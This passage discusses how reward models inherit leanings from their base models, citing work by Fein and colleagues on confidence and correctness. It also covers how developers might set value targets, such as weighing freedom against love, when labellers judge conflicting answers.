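A reward model gets much of its skill with new wordings and safety questions from its base model, so removing everything it inherited would make it worse. When Fein and colleagues removed the signal for confidence from the Llama-based models, they also removed information about which answers were right.

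An inherited leaning can also be useful. Preference data never cover every situation. In a medical case they don't cover, for example, a base model's tendency to favour caution may be a better guide than the random starting weights of a new head. A reward model has to rank the answers somehow, so removing one leaning always leaves another in its place.

For some flaws, it is easy to agree on what the reward model should do instead. Hardly anyone wants it to prefer a wrong answer because it is shorter. Fein and colleagues could therefore specify how answers should rank before they tested how reward models handle uncertainty: a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a confident wrong one.

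There is no correct way to rank freedom and love. A developer could aim for equal weight, the average preference of some population, or whatever each user prefers, and each target would produce a different reward model. Equal weight isn't neutral, because it would be wrong for any group of people who care more about one than the other. If developers leave the choice to their labellers, the values of a few dozen contractors may replace those of the base model. Developers who want to change an inherited value can at least state the target in advance and ask people from the groups the model will serve to judge answers in which the two values conflict.
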